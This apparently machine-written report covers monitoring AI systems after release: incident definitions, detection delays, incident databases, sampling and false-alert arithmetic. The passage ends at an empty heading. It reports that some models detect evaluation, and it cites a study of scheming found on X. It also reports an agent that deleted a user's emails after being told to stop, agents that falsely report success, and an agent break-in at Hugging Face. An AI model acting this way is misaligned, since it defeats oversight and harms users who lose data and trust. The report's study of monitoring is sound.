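# Monitoring AI systems after release: what cases of privacy leaks, wrong decisions and irretrievable outputs show

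## What counts as a privacy breach, a decision failure or an uncontainable output?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after an organisation has started using it. The organisation that runs the system is its operator, whether it built the system or bought it. An operator may be a company with a chatbot on its website, a hospital whose software flags patients at risk, or a welfare agency whose program calculates what people owe. Software engineers have long monitored running programs for crashes, slow responses and break-ins. AI systems are harder to monitor because they can run at normal speed, without error messages, while giving wrong answers or showing one customer's data to another.

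In this report, an incident is an event in which the operation or use of an AI system caused harm or put people at risk of it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes them, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act count only events that led to harm. The wider definition is more useful for studying monitoring, because a fault that harmed nobody can leave the same traces in an operator's records as one that did.

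### The three kinds of failure

A privacy breach is the exposure of personal or confidential data to someone who should not have it. For example, an airline's assistant shows one passenger another passenger's passport number.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also counts the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or destruction of personal data as a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sorts breaches into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). In this report, "privacy breach" covers only the confidentiality type, but it extends to trade secrets and source code, which need not be about any person. The EDPB also notes that a security incident can come from an organisation's own processing of data, without an outside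 attacker, as happened with the airline's assistant.

A decision failure is a wrong outcome that seriously affects a person and that an automated system produced or steered. For example, a bank's scoring program confuses two customers with the same name, and the bank refuses one of them a mortgage because of the other's debts. If a loan officer signs the refusal but relies on the score, the event still counts because the system steered the decision.

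An uncontainable output is content or an action by an AI system that its operator cannot withdraw or undo after discovering it. For example, an image generator produces a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe, and thousands of people save it before the operator deletes the original.

In that example the operator has lost control because copies exist outside its reach. The same can happen to a whole model. A participant in a 2025 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as "impossible to retract". Control can also fail because an action has changed someone else's system. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, deletes records on another company's server, the operator can switch the agent off within seconds, but the records will still be gone.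 Only the other company can restore them, and it must first discover that they were deleted.

The difference affects what monitoring can achieve. The most useful check against copying runs before the content leaves the system. When an agent has acted on someone else's machines, the operator also needs an exact record of what the agent touched, to tell the owners what to repair.

An event can fall into more than one of these categories. If a chatbot publishes medical records on the open web, that is a privacy breach, and once strangers have copied the records, they are also an uncontainable output.

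### Why tests before release are not enough

In March 2026, NIST published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), as AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any measurement in that period, continuous or not. Both a yearly audit and an alarm that checks every reply therefore qualify. The definition covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not wider indicators such as how many firms have adopted AI.

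Developers now commonly test their systems before release, and Rao and colleagues consider those tests valuable. They give several reasons why the tests fall short:

- Testers work in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the variety of things that real users do.
- The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so one good result is no promise about the next.
- A released system includes servers, tools and filters as well as a model, and each adds places where something can go wrong.
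- Researchers have found models that detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

A system can also become less accurate after it is tested because the world changes. This is called drift, and it happens when the system's inputs change over time or when the relationship between those inputs and the right answer changes. A test on last year's data cannot detect drift that has happened since.

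Tests still have one advantage, because they can find a fault before it hurts anybody. Monitoring that examines outputs after they have gone out can only prevent the next failure, which is a serious limitation when an output is uncontainable.

The NIST report draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers, a collection that began with 23 and grew through citations and suggestions. Reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into categories. The report puts attendance at over 250 people, although its figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. This method yields a good inventory of what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show which form of monitoring catches the most failures, and the report does not claim that it does. The report mainly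 addresses generative AI, though it presents the concepts as relevant to other machine learning.

The table lists NIST's six categories of monitoring and the question each addresses. The right-hand column, which links the categories to kinds of failure, is not from NIST and is based on the definitions above.

| Category | Question | Failures it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Decision failures, especially those from drift |
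| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Privacy breaches that begin in servers and databases |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Decision failures where staff rely on a score; privacy breaches where users misunderstand a feature |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Privacy breaches; uncontainable outputs |
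| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | All three kinds, where a law or the terms of use forbid the conduct |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Decision failures across many people; outputs that spread |

Operational monitoring helps against privacy breaches only if it also records whose data went to whom. Operators usually measure whether a service is up and how fast it responds, and a server can meet both standards while sending one customer's file to another.

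### The stages of an incident

Judging whether an operator noticed a failure late requires defined moments to measure between. Definitions from cybersecurity are a starting point. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish an event (anything observable that involves computing equipment) from an adverse event, which has a negative consequence, and from an incident. They note that telling whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further analysis.

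European privacy regulators make a similar distinction between suspecting a breach and being aware of one. The EDPB uses "initial alert" for the moment when an organisation first suspects a breach. The organisation becomes "aware" when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data, and it may carry out a short investigation in between. The GDPR's 72-hour period for telling the regulator runs from awareness, but an organisation cannot gain time by ignoring an initial alert, because the EDPB expects it to act on any it receives. Sometimes the two moments coincide, for instance when a stranger reports receiving customer data by mistake and encloses the data.

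This invented example uses five stages. A travel company runs a chatbot that looks up bookings, and one morning the company installs a software update.

| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The failure begins | 09:00: the update goes live with a fault that sometimes fetches the wrong customer's booking |
| Earliest available signal | The first recorded fact from which the operator could have recognised the failure | 09:20: the server log records a reply whose account number differs from that of the logged-in customer |
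| First alert | Someone or something draws the operator's attention to a possible failure | 13:10: a customer tells the helpdesk that the chatbot gave her a stranger's home address |
| Recognition | The operator is reasonably certain that a failure has occurred | 15:40: an engineer finds the mismatched account numbers in the log |
| Containment | The operator stops the failure | 16:25: the company removes the update |

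The detection delay is the time from start to recognition, and the response delay is the time from recognition to containment:

Detection delay = 15:40 − 09:00 = 6 hours 40 minutes

Response delay = 16:25 − 15:40 = 45 minutes

The detection delay has three parts. For the first 20 minutes there was nothing to find. For the next 3 hours 50 minutes the evidence was in a log that nobody was checking. The investigation after the customer's complaint took another 2 hours 30 minutes. An automatic comparison of the two account numbers could have raised an alert at 09:20. If the investigation had then taken just as long, recognition would have come at 11:50, and the detection delay would have been 2 hours 50 minutes. A faster engineering team could have shortened the investigation but not the hours before the complaint.

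Containment here means only stopping further disclosure. The chatbot stops giving out addresses at 16:25, but people who have already read one still know it.

Real incidents are rarely this easy to date. Drift has no clear start, and a fault in a model's training data exists before release. Sidhu and colleagues list two related open problems for the field: when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. It can also be hard to say when a problem was recognised, since helpdesk staff may know of it for weeks before anyone with the power to act does. Any delay calculated for a real case depends on how these questions are settled, so it is often more honest to report a range than a single figure.

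### Where a failure begins and which monitor can see it

In the travel company's case, the language model correctly summarized the booking it received, but the booking was someone else's, so no examination of the model would have found the fault.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a business system with the same property. It looked up documents and wrote answers from them. Systems of this type convert each document and question into a list of numbers, then pick the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A scheduled job reconverted the documents with a different model, but the system kept converting questions with the old one. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search component still returned the usual number of documents, most of them now irrelevant, and the language model still wrote fluent answers. Nine days passed before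 a user's complaint led to an investigation.

This was a silent failure, one that triggers no monitoring alert. Paul and Nandy classed 51% of the 150 incidents they studied as silent degradation, and found that silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Their sample came from open-source projects and a small number of companies, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The mechanism is still convincing. Each component passed its own checks, and the fault lay between them. In experiments on a test system, Paul and Nandy placed checks between components. One raised an alarm when average similarity fell below 0.62, a level that would have separated the healthy state from the faulty one in the nine-day case. That check and another comparing each answer with its source documents together caught 73% of the silent faults. The experiments covered only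 one design, with six components, outside live use.

Failures begin in six main places, and each calls for its own kind of monitoring.

- In the training data, a developer may have included private records or a sample that represents some groups badly. Server measurements stay normal. The fault is visible only in the outputs, as text that repeats a real person's details or as error rates that differ between groups.
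- In the model, the fault is a wrong judgement or harmful content. Operators look for it with automatic filters on inputs and outputs, slower checks of the conversations those filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs.
- The serving software consists of the databases, temporary stores and indexes that carry requests to the model and answers back. Here the operator has to compare records across components, as in the account-number check.
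- A product feature can do harm while it works exactly as designed. If users press a "share" button without realising that it makes their conversation public, there is no error to detect. The operator has to find out what users believe the button does, or search the public web for their conversations.
- Permissions determine what a system may reach. An agent with a password that its task does not require may write harmless replies while it alters files elsewhere, so the operator needs a log of its actions and a list of what it is allowed to touch.
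- In the organisation, the fault may be an unlawful rule, or a complaints queue that nobody reads. A program that applies a wrong rule without error will look perfect on the organisation's own dashboard. The evidence is in complaints, outside audits and the reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that a review or appeal overturns.

The visible symptom does not show which part of a system failed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives three different causes for the complaint that a model returned wrong output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court case, lawyers submitted citations that a chatbot had invented because there was no check on the citations. A system that quotes outdated regulations may have a stale document index. In a third system, the answers may have shifted because the supplier updated the model, although the operator changed nothing. An operator that responds to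 all three by testing the model more thoroughly will fix at most one of them.

Supplier updates also show that the operator does not always have the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues note that signals of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of other applications. Some harms are so diffuse that neither the developer nor the operator can detect them, so detection depends on reports from the people affected. The available counts of who notices incidents first differ considerably.

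### Rule-based systems and laboratory tests

Some of the best-documented decision failures involved no machine learning. Officials chose a rule, programmers coded it, and a computer applied it to everyone. These cases belong beside the AI cases because the operators had the same job of noticing when a system that ran without technical error was producing wrong results for many people. They also provide a comparison for judging how far the opacity of modern AI models explains late detection. If a wrong rule that staff could read in plain language stays in use for years, opacity cannot be the whole explanation.

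Other cases arose during a laboratory's internal tests, before any release, so they strictly fall outside NIST's definition of post-deployment. But the OECD's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, which includes tests. The wider scope makes sense for agents because one that leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's server causes that organisation the same trouble as a released product would. A laboratory also chooses what to record during its own tests, so these cases show how quickly an operator notices a failure when it controls both the system and the logs.

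## Who notices AI failures first, and how late?

In the public record, people outside the operator notice most AI failures first. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents and found that the operator's internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5.0%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court proceedings brought the other 456 to light. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher share in Microsoft's internal records, where automated monitors had raised 61.7% of the incidents in the company's generative AI services.

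The first figure covers failures that reached a public database, usually through the news, while the second covers internal tickets, many of them for slow or failed services. Neither measures the share of all AI failures that operators catch themselves. Among failures that somebody notices, that share is probably higher than 5%, because operators can fix a failure without telling anyone.

### The count of 480 incidents

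The sample comes from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,365 records at the time. Mumtaz and colleagues first kept the 1,123 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after release. They then removed malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568. Finally, they removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. These exclusions suit a study of operators' duties, but the 5% figure does not cover cases such as voice-cloning fraud.

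A program then searched the text of the reports and the database's fields for signs that the operator had met nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk framework from NIST. For instance, it treated keywords for recall, suspension or shutdown as evidence that the operator had withdrawn the system. For each provision that applied, the program marked the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence. Mumtaz and colleagues leave a comparison of these ratings with expert judgements to future work.

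Incidents detected internally were at least partially compliant with the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after release far more often than those detected externally. The rate was 87.5% (21 of 24) for internally detected incidents and 5.3% (about 24 of 456) for externally detected ones. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was less than one in a thousand.

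The comparison is partly circular, however. The program determined compliance with the monitoring duty from how the incident was detected and whether the reports contained words about monitoring, so an incident detected by internal monitoring was likely to count as compliant. The statistical test cannot correct for this because it shows only that the two labels are associated.

The internal group is also so small that reclassifying one incident would change its rate by about four percentage points. Mumtaz and colleagues point out that operators that monitor their systems may be better run in general, which could explain their better record. The paper also measures compliance against the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, more than four years after the sample begins. The Act's monitoring duty did not yet apply to any of these incidents. "Non-compliant" means only that the public reports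 contained no sign of monitoring. The operator may have broken no law, and it may have had monitors that no journalist mentioned.

If the labels are roughly right, about 45 incidents showed signs of monitoring, and an outsider still noticed the failure first in more than half of them.

### How an incident reaches a public database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a failure must pass through to be entered in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

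A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country is an example of a failure that is unlikely to come to public attention. No applicant has the money to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. A shocking reply from a US chatbot comes to public attention easily because it can go viral, and the company has to comment.

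When an operator catches its own failure, it usually doesn't publish the record. Suppose a bank's engineers see a model's error rate rise at noon, trace the failure to the model and withdraw it by one o'clock. They write up the incident but have no reason to publish it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, and that outsiders cannot analyse incident records that developers keep to themselves.

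The databases also depend heavily on the press. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submitted incidents they had read about in articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. The OECD's monitor takes groups of news articles from a commercial platform and uses language models to pick out the incidents. It works in four-day windows, so a story that runs for months can turn into several entries.

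Reliance on outside reports skews the record of AI failures in several ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, argues that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, all of which came through third parties such as journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. It argues that slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, are under-counted because they rarely produce a single event to report. Under-counting may also be getting worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI pushes the counts up, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger.

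### How far off the 5% figure could be

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose people notice 1,000 AI failures in a year, and operators are first to notice half of them and outsiders the other half. Operators fix most of theirs quietly, so only 1% (5 failures) reach the database. Outsiders complain, sue and write articles, so 19% of theirs (95 failures) do. Operators would then be first to notice 5% of the incidents in the database, a tenth of their true share of 50%.

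The error depends on one ratio, *r*: how many times likelier a failure is to reach the database if an outsider noticed it first. The sample of 480 has 24 internal detections to 456 external ones, or 1 to 19. Correcting for *r* gives:

Share that operators noticed first = *r* / (*r* + 19)

| Value of *r* | Share that operators noticed first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 50 | 72% |

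The true value of *r* is unknown, because calculating it would require counting the failures that operators never disclosed. A value of 1 is implausible, because operators would have to publicise their own failures as often as outsiders do.

The calculation leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. If the example had another 1,000 of those, operators would have caught 500 of 2,000 failures, or 25%. So even a perfectly corrected figure would overstate the share of failures that operators catch.

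### What Microsoft's own records show

Chen and colleagues used Microsoft's internal incident database, which doesn't depend on news coverage, with records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the incidents in other cloud services. The AI services also had more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and their incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate. Chen and colleagues link the longer times partly to human reports, which engineers often had to pass between teams.

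One reason for the difference is that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. One monitor Chen and colleagues reproduce raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It will detect a server that stops answering, but not a model that answers every call badly. Bad answers made up 14.5% of the serious incidents they studied in depth, and it was often users who reported them.

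These figures have limits. "People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so 38.3% is not the share that outsiders found. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, when monitoring is likely to be incomplete. Microsoft also has more monitoring tools than most operators. A ticket system for cloud customers is a poor source of data on decision failures, since a person harmed by an application that runs on Microsoft's servers will rarely know to report it there.

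### How long failures go unnoticed

*Evaluation Blindness*, by the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj, gives detection times for 36 incidents taken from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as silent failures, which were found only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. That is close to Paul and Nandy's 51%, but neither sample is random, so the match may be a coincidence. The median detection time for all 36 incidents was 72 hours.

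| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as a server running out of memory | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as an outdated document index | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced update by the supplier | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
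| Evaluation, where the measurements themselves mislead | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |

This order is plausible because a server that runs out of memory returns error messages within seconds, whereas a misleading test returns a good score. Drift falls between the two. In March 2023, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 model found that it had begun to follow instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Their forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

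The individual numbers are much less reliable than the order. Two of the classes have only four incidents each. Evaluation failures count as silent by definition, and without them the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj assigned all the labels herself. A second engineer, whose own research she cites, labelled only the type of failure for 20 incidents and agreed with her on all of them. No one has independently checked which incidents were silent or how long they took to detect.

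The sample also mixes very different systems. It includes language-model products, a self-driving Waymo car and the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Horizon's failures went unrecognised for years, so an overall median of 72 hours is a poor guide to any one kind of system. Bajaj also wrote 14 synthetic incidents based on anonymised company experience and excluded them from the 53% figure. These include all the examples of a sixth type, operational failure, such as when nobody has set up the necessary alert. She found no adequately documented public incident that belonged only to that type.

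### How outsiders find failures

A complaint from an outsider is often the first alert to an AI failure, but users can report only what they can see. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, although the airline did not allow this. He could compare the chatbot's promise with what the airline then did, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Someone denied a loan because of a faulty credit score has nothing to compare the decision with. Journalists and researchers can sometimes find such a failure by collecting many refusals and looking for a pattern.

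Courts can require an operator to hand over documents, so they often produce the most detailed account of a failure. But they are slow, and they act only when someone has the time and money to bring a claim.

Researchers can also search public posts systematically. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked on the social network X for cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and worked in four steps:

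1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and kept the doubtful ones, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model read the posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5, the level at which the evidence is clear and an ordinary error is the less likely explanation.
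4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

In a test, the stronger model scored 52 posts that two human reviewers had also scored. Its agreement with their consensus (0.77, where 1 is perfect) was slightly higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other (0.70).

The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents. In one of the 698, an agent with access to a user's inbox deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. The user noticed at once, but few newspapers would report such an incident. Searching posts can also be much faster than waiting for incident databases, which may take weeks or months to add a report.

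The method is good at showing that a kind of failure exists, but much weaker at showing how common it is. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. They acknowledge that the increase could come from wider use of agents, changes in what people report, or changes in the models. Screenshots can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood its instructions. Almost three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. Employees bound by confidentiality cannot post what they see, so failures inside companies are probably under-represented here too.

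### What vendors' disclosure policies accept

Security researchers look for faults deliberately, but they need somewhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, using data up to August 2025. It found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, while another 40% paid rewards for valid reports. Only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI, and those vendors differed on what they would accept.

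| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in the model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors give practical reasons for the exclusions. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI says that problems in a model's behaviour are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly. These are fair reasons not to pay a reward, but vendors can still learn about a failure from a report even if no quick repair exists.

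The policies therefore suit some failures much better than others. A researcher who finds that a chatbot reveals other customers' bookings can report a privacy breach to most vendors that have a reporting channel, but if a scoring program wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, that person has no security flaw to report. Piao and colleagues linked 47 of the vendors to about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that 41% of the entries concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems.

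Vendors can do more about AI flaws than their written policies promise. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, does not mention such flaws, but the company has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a separate reporting channel and by monitoring use, though they do not argue for including such problems in reward programmes. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, already direct AI problems to a separate form or address, without offering a reward.

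## How can one tell whether monitoring would have caught a failure earlier?

After an AI failure becomes public, critics and operators often say that a particular monitor would have caught it sooner. Nobody can observe this directly, because the monitor was not running. The claim's value depends on the evidence for it and on what else the monitor would have flagged.

### Three grades of evidence

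The strongest evidence comes from a replay test, in which the operator runs the new monitor over recorded activity from the time of the failure and notes when the first alert would have come. OpenAI ran this test on records of its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reported that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

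A fair replay uses only data that existed at the time, and a monitor whose settings were chosen without data from the incident. It also has to cover ordinary days. At the invented travel company, the check for mismatched account numbers would have raised an alert at 09:20. Suppose the company also replays the check over the previous month and finds 300 alerts a day, because parents look up their children's trips and assistants look up their managers'. Staff would then have had many harmless alerts to review, and might not have reached the one from 09:20 before the customer complained at 13:10.

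A documented signal that nobody used is weaker evidence. A log entry, an email or a complaint proves that the information existed at a known time, but not that anyone would have understood it. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the same agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another monitor that raised the same alert might have led to the same decision.

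The weakest evidence is an inference from how the failure worked. *Evaluation Blindness* attributes Air Canada's false promise of a bereavement fare to the lack of a component that checked the chatbot's statements against the airline's policies. Such a check could plausibly have stopped the promise. But without a test, nobody knows how reliably it would have matched a freely worded answer to the right rule, or how many correct answers it would have blocked. Outsiders can usually offer only this kind of evidence, because the operator holds the logs.

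| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay test | When the monitor would have raised an alert | Whether staff would have acted on it |
| Documented signal that nobody used | That the information existed at a known time | Whether anyone would have recognised what it meant |
| Inference from how the failure worked | That a suitable monitor is conceivable | Whether it would have worked, and when |

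Some evidence falls between these grades. In the nine-day search failure that Paul and Nandy described, average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, so an alarm set at 0.62 separates the two states. But those averages don't show how often similarity drops below 0.62 in a healthy week.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it.

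In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence that presented one outcome as true. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four had false information.

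In one version, students who had not been told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six such sub-experiments on four events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the text on a seven-point scale. In another version of the experiment, the fact that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students told that the British had won and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkas had won. Similarly, an investigator reading a server log after an incident may see one line among thousands as a warning because they know what followed.

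Trying to disregard the outcome helped little. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the effect was 8.7 points. An investigator judging what the engineers on duty should have seen has the same task.

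In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff traces the research on hindsight bias partly to a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which examined how critics blamed the American naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. He also distinguishes the bias from genuine learning. Once the travel company knows that its software can mix up customers, it should take mismatched account numbers more seriously. That is a good reason to install the check now, but it is little evidence of what an engineer could have concluded that morning.

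Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.17) that varied with people's familiarity with the task. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failed.

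With results this mixed, there is no standard correction for an investigator's judgement. It is better to rely on that judgement less. The operator can set the monitor's rules before the replay, or mix records from the day of the incident with records from ordinary days and ask reviewers which ones look alarming.

### How many outputs an operator has to check

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions and the operator checks *n* sessions chosen at random. The chance that one session is free of the failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore:

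Chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This chance reaches 95% when (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 0.05. When *p* is small, that takes about 3/*p* checks, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A failure that occurs in one of every 100 sessions requires about 300 checks, and a failure in one of every 10,000 requires about 30,000.

Human review rarely reaches such numbers. If a service has a million sessions a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong, it produces 100 failures a day. Staff who read 200 sessions a day would need 150 days for a 95% chance of having read even one failure, and by then there would have been 15,000.

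The same arithmetic limits what an operator can conclude from a clean sample. If staff check *n* outputs and find no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Evaluation Blindness* proposes that systems for uses such as credit decisions or medical triage should have at most one failure per 1,000 requests, with severe failures counting more than once. Even if every failure counted only once, an operator would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no failure to support a claim that its system meets the limit.

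These figures apply only if the sample is random and reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the required sample doubles. If a fault affects only customers who write in Welsh, a sample of all customers will contain few of their sessions, so the operator should sample that group separately.

The formula also assumes that the operator knows what failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures of a type that testers have not yet seen. It builds on the Good-Turing estimator, a statistical method from 1953 that can estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If five types of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000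 test sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 0.5%.

Developers often look at test results before deciding whether to continue, and a guarantee calculated for a fixed sample size does not cover this. Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer looks. On recorded sessions of coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simple version of the older method corrected for repeated looks. The basic version of Li and colleagues' method assumes that the tests resemble later use. An extension covers known differences, but drift after release is usually unknown.

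### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

An automatic detector can check every output, which removes the need to sample, but most of the outputs it flags can be harmless. Suppose a system produces one million outputs a day, ten of them harmful. The detector flags 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). On an average day, it would flag nine harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones.

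True alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About one alert in 1,100 is real. At two minutes per alert, reading them all would take 334 hours a day, the work of about 42 full-time staff. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add just one true alert. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because test sets usually contain many more failures than ordinary use. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that report success when they have not completed the task. It tested a simple detector, trained on word patterns, on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. A language model acting as judge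 caught only 13% at the same flag rate. The paper recommends using the detector to choose which runs a person should review, not to act without human review.

By those numbers, about 7% of the runs were false successes, and the detector flagged about 5% of the other runs. If the error rates stayed the same and ten outputs in a million were failures, the detector would produce about seven true alerts and 54,000 false ones.

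Some monitors have very low alert rates. OpenAI monitored its employees' sessions with coding agents for five months, and IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions. That is fewer than one in 10,000, or about seven a day, and many came from OpenAI's tests. No real session triggered the highest alert level. The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only failures that employees noticed, so the number that both they and the monitor missed is unknown.

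In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think-tank researcher Anselm Küsters argues that monitoring agents' written reasoning offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one run is different from running an alert system across millions of runs. OpenAI's figures suggest that the number of alerts can be manageable at that scale. But a monitor may also produce few alerts because it misses many problems, so the figures don't establish that monitoring offers much protection in practice.

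### What triage and second-stage review change

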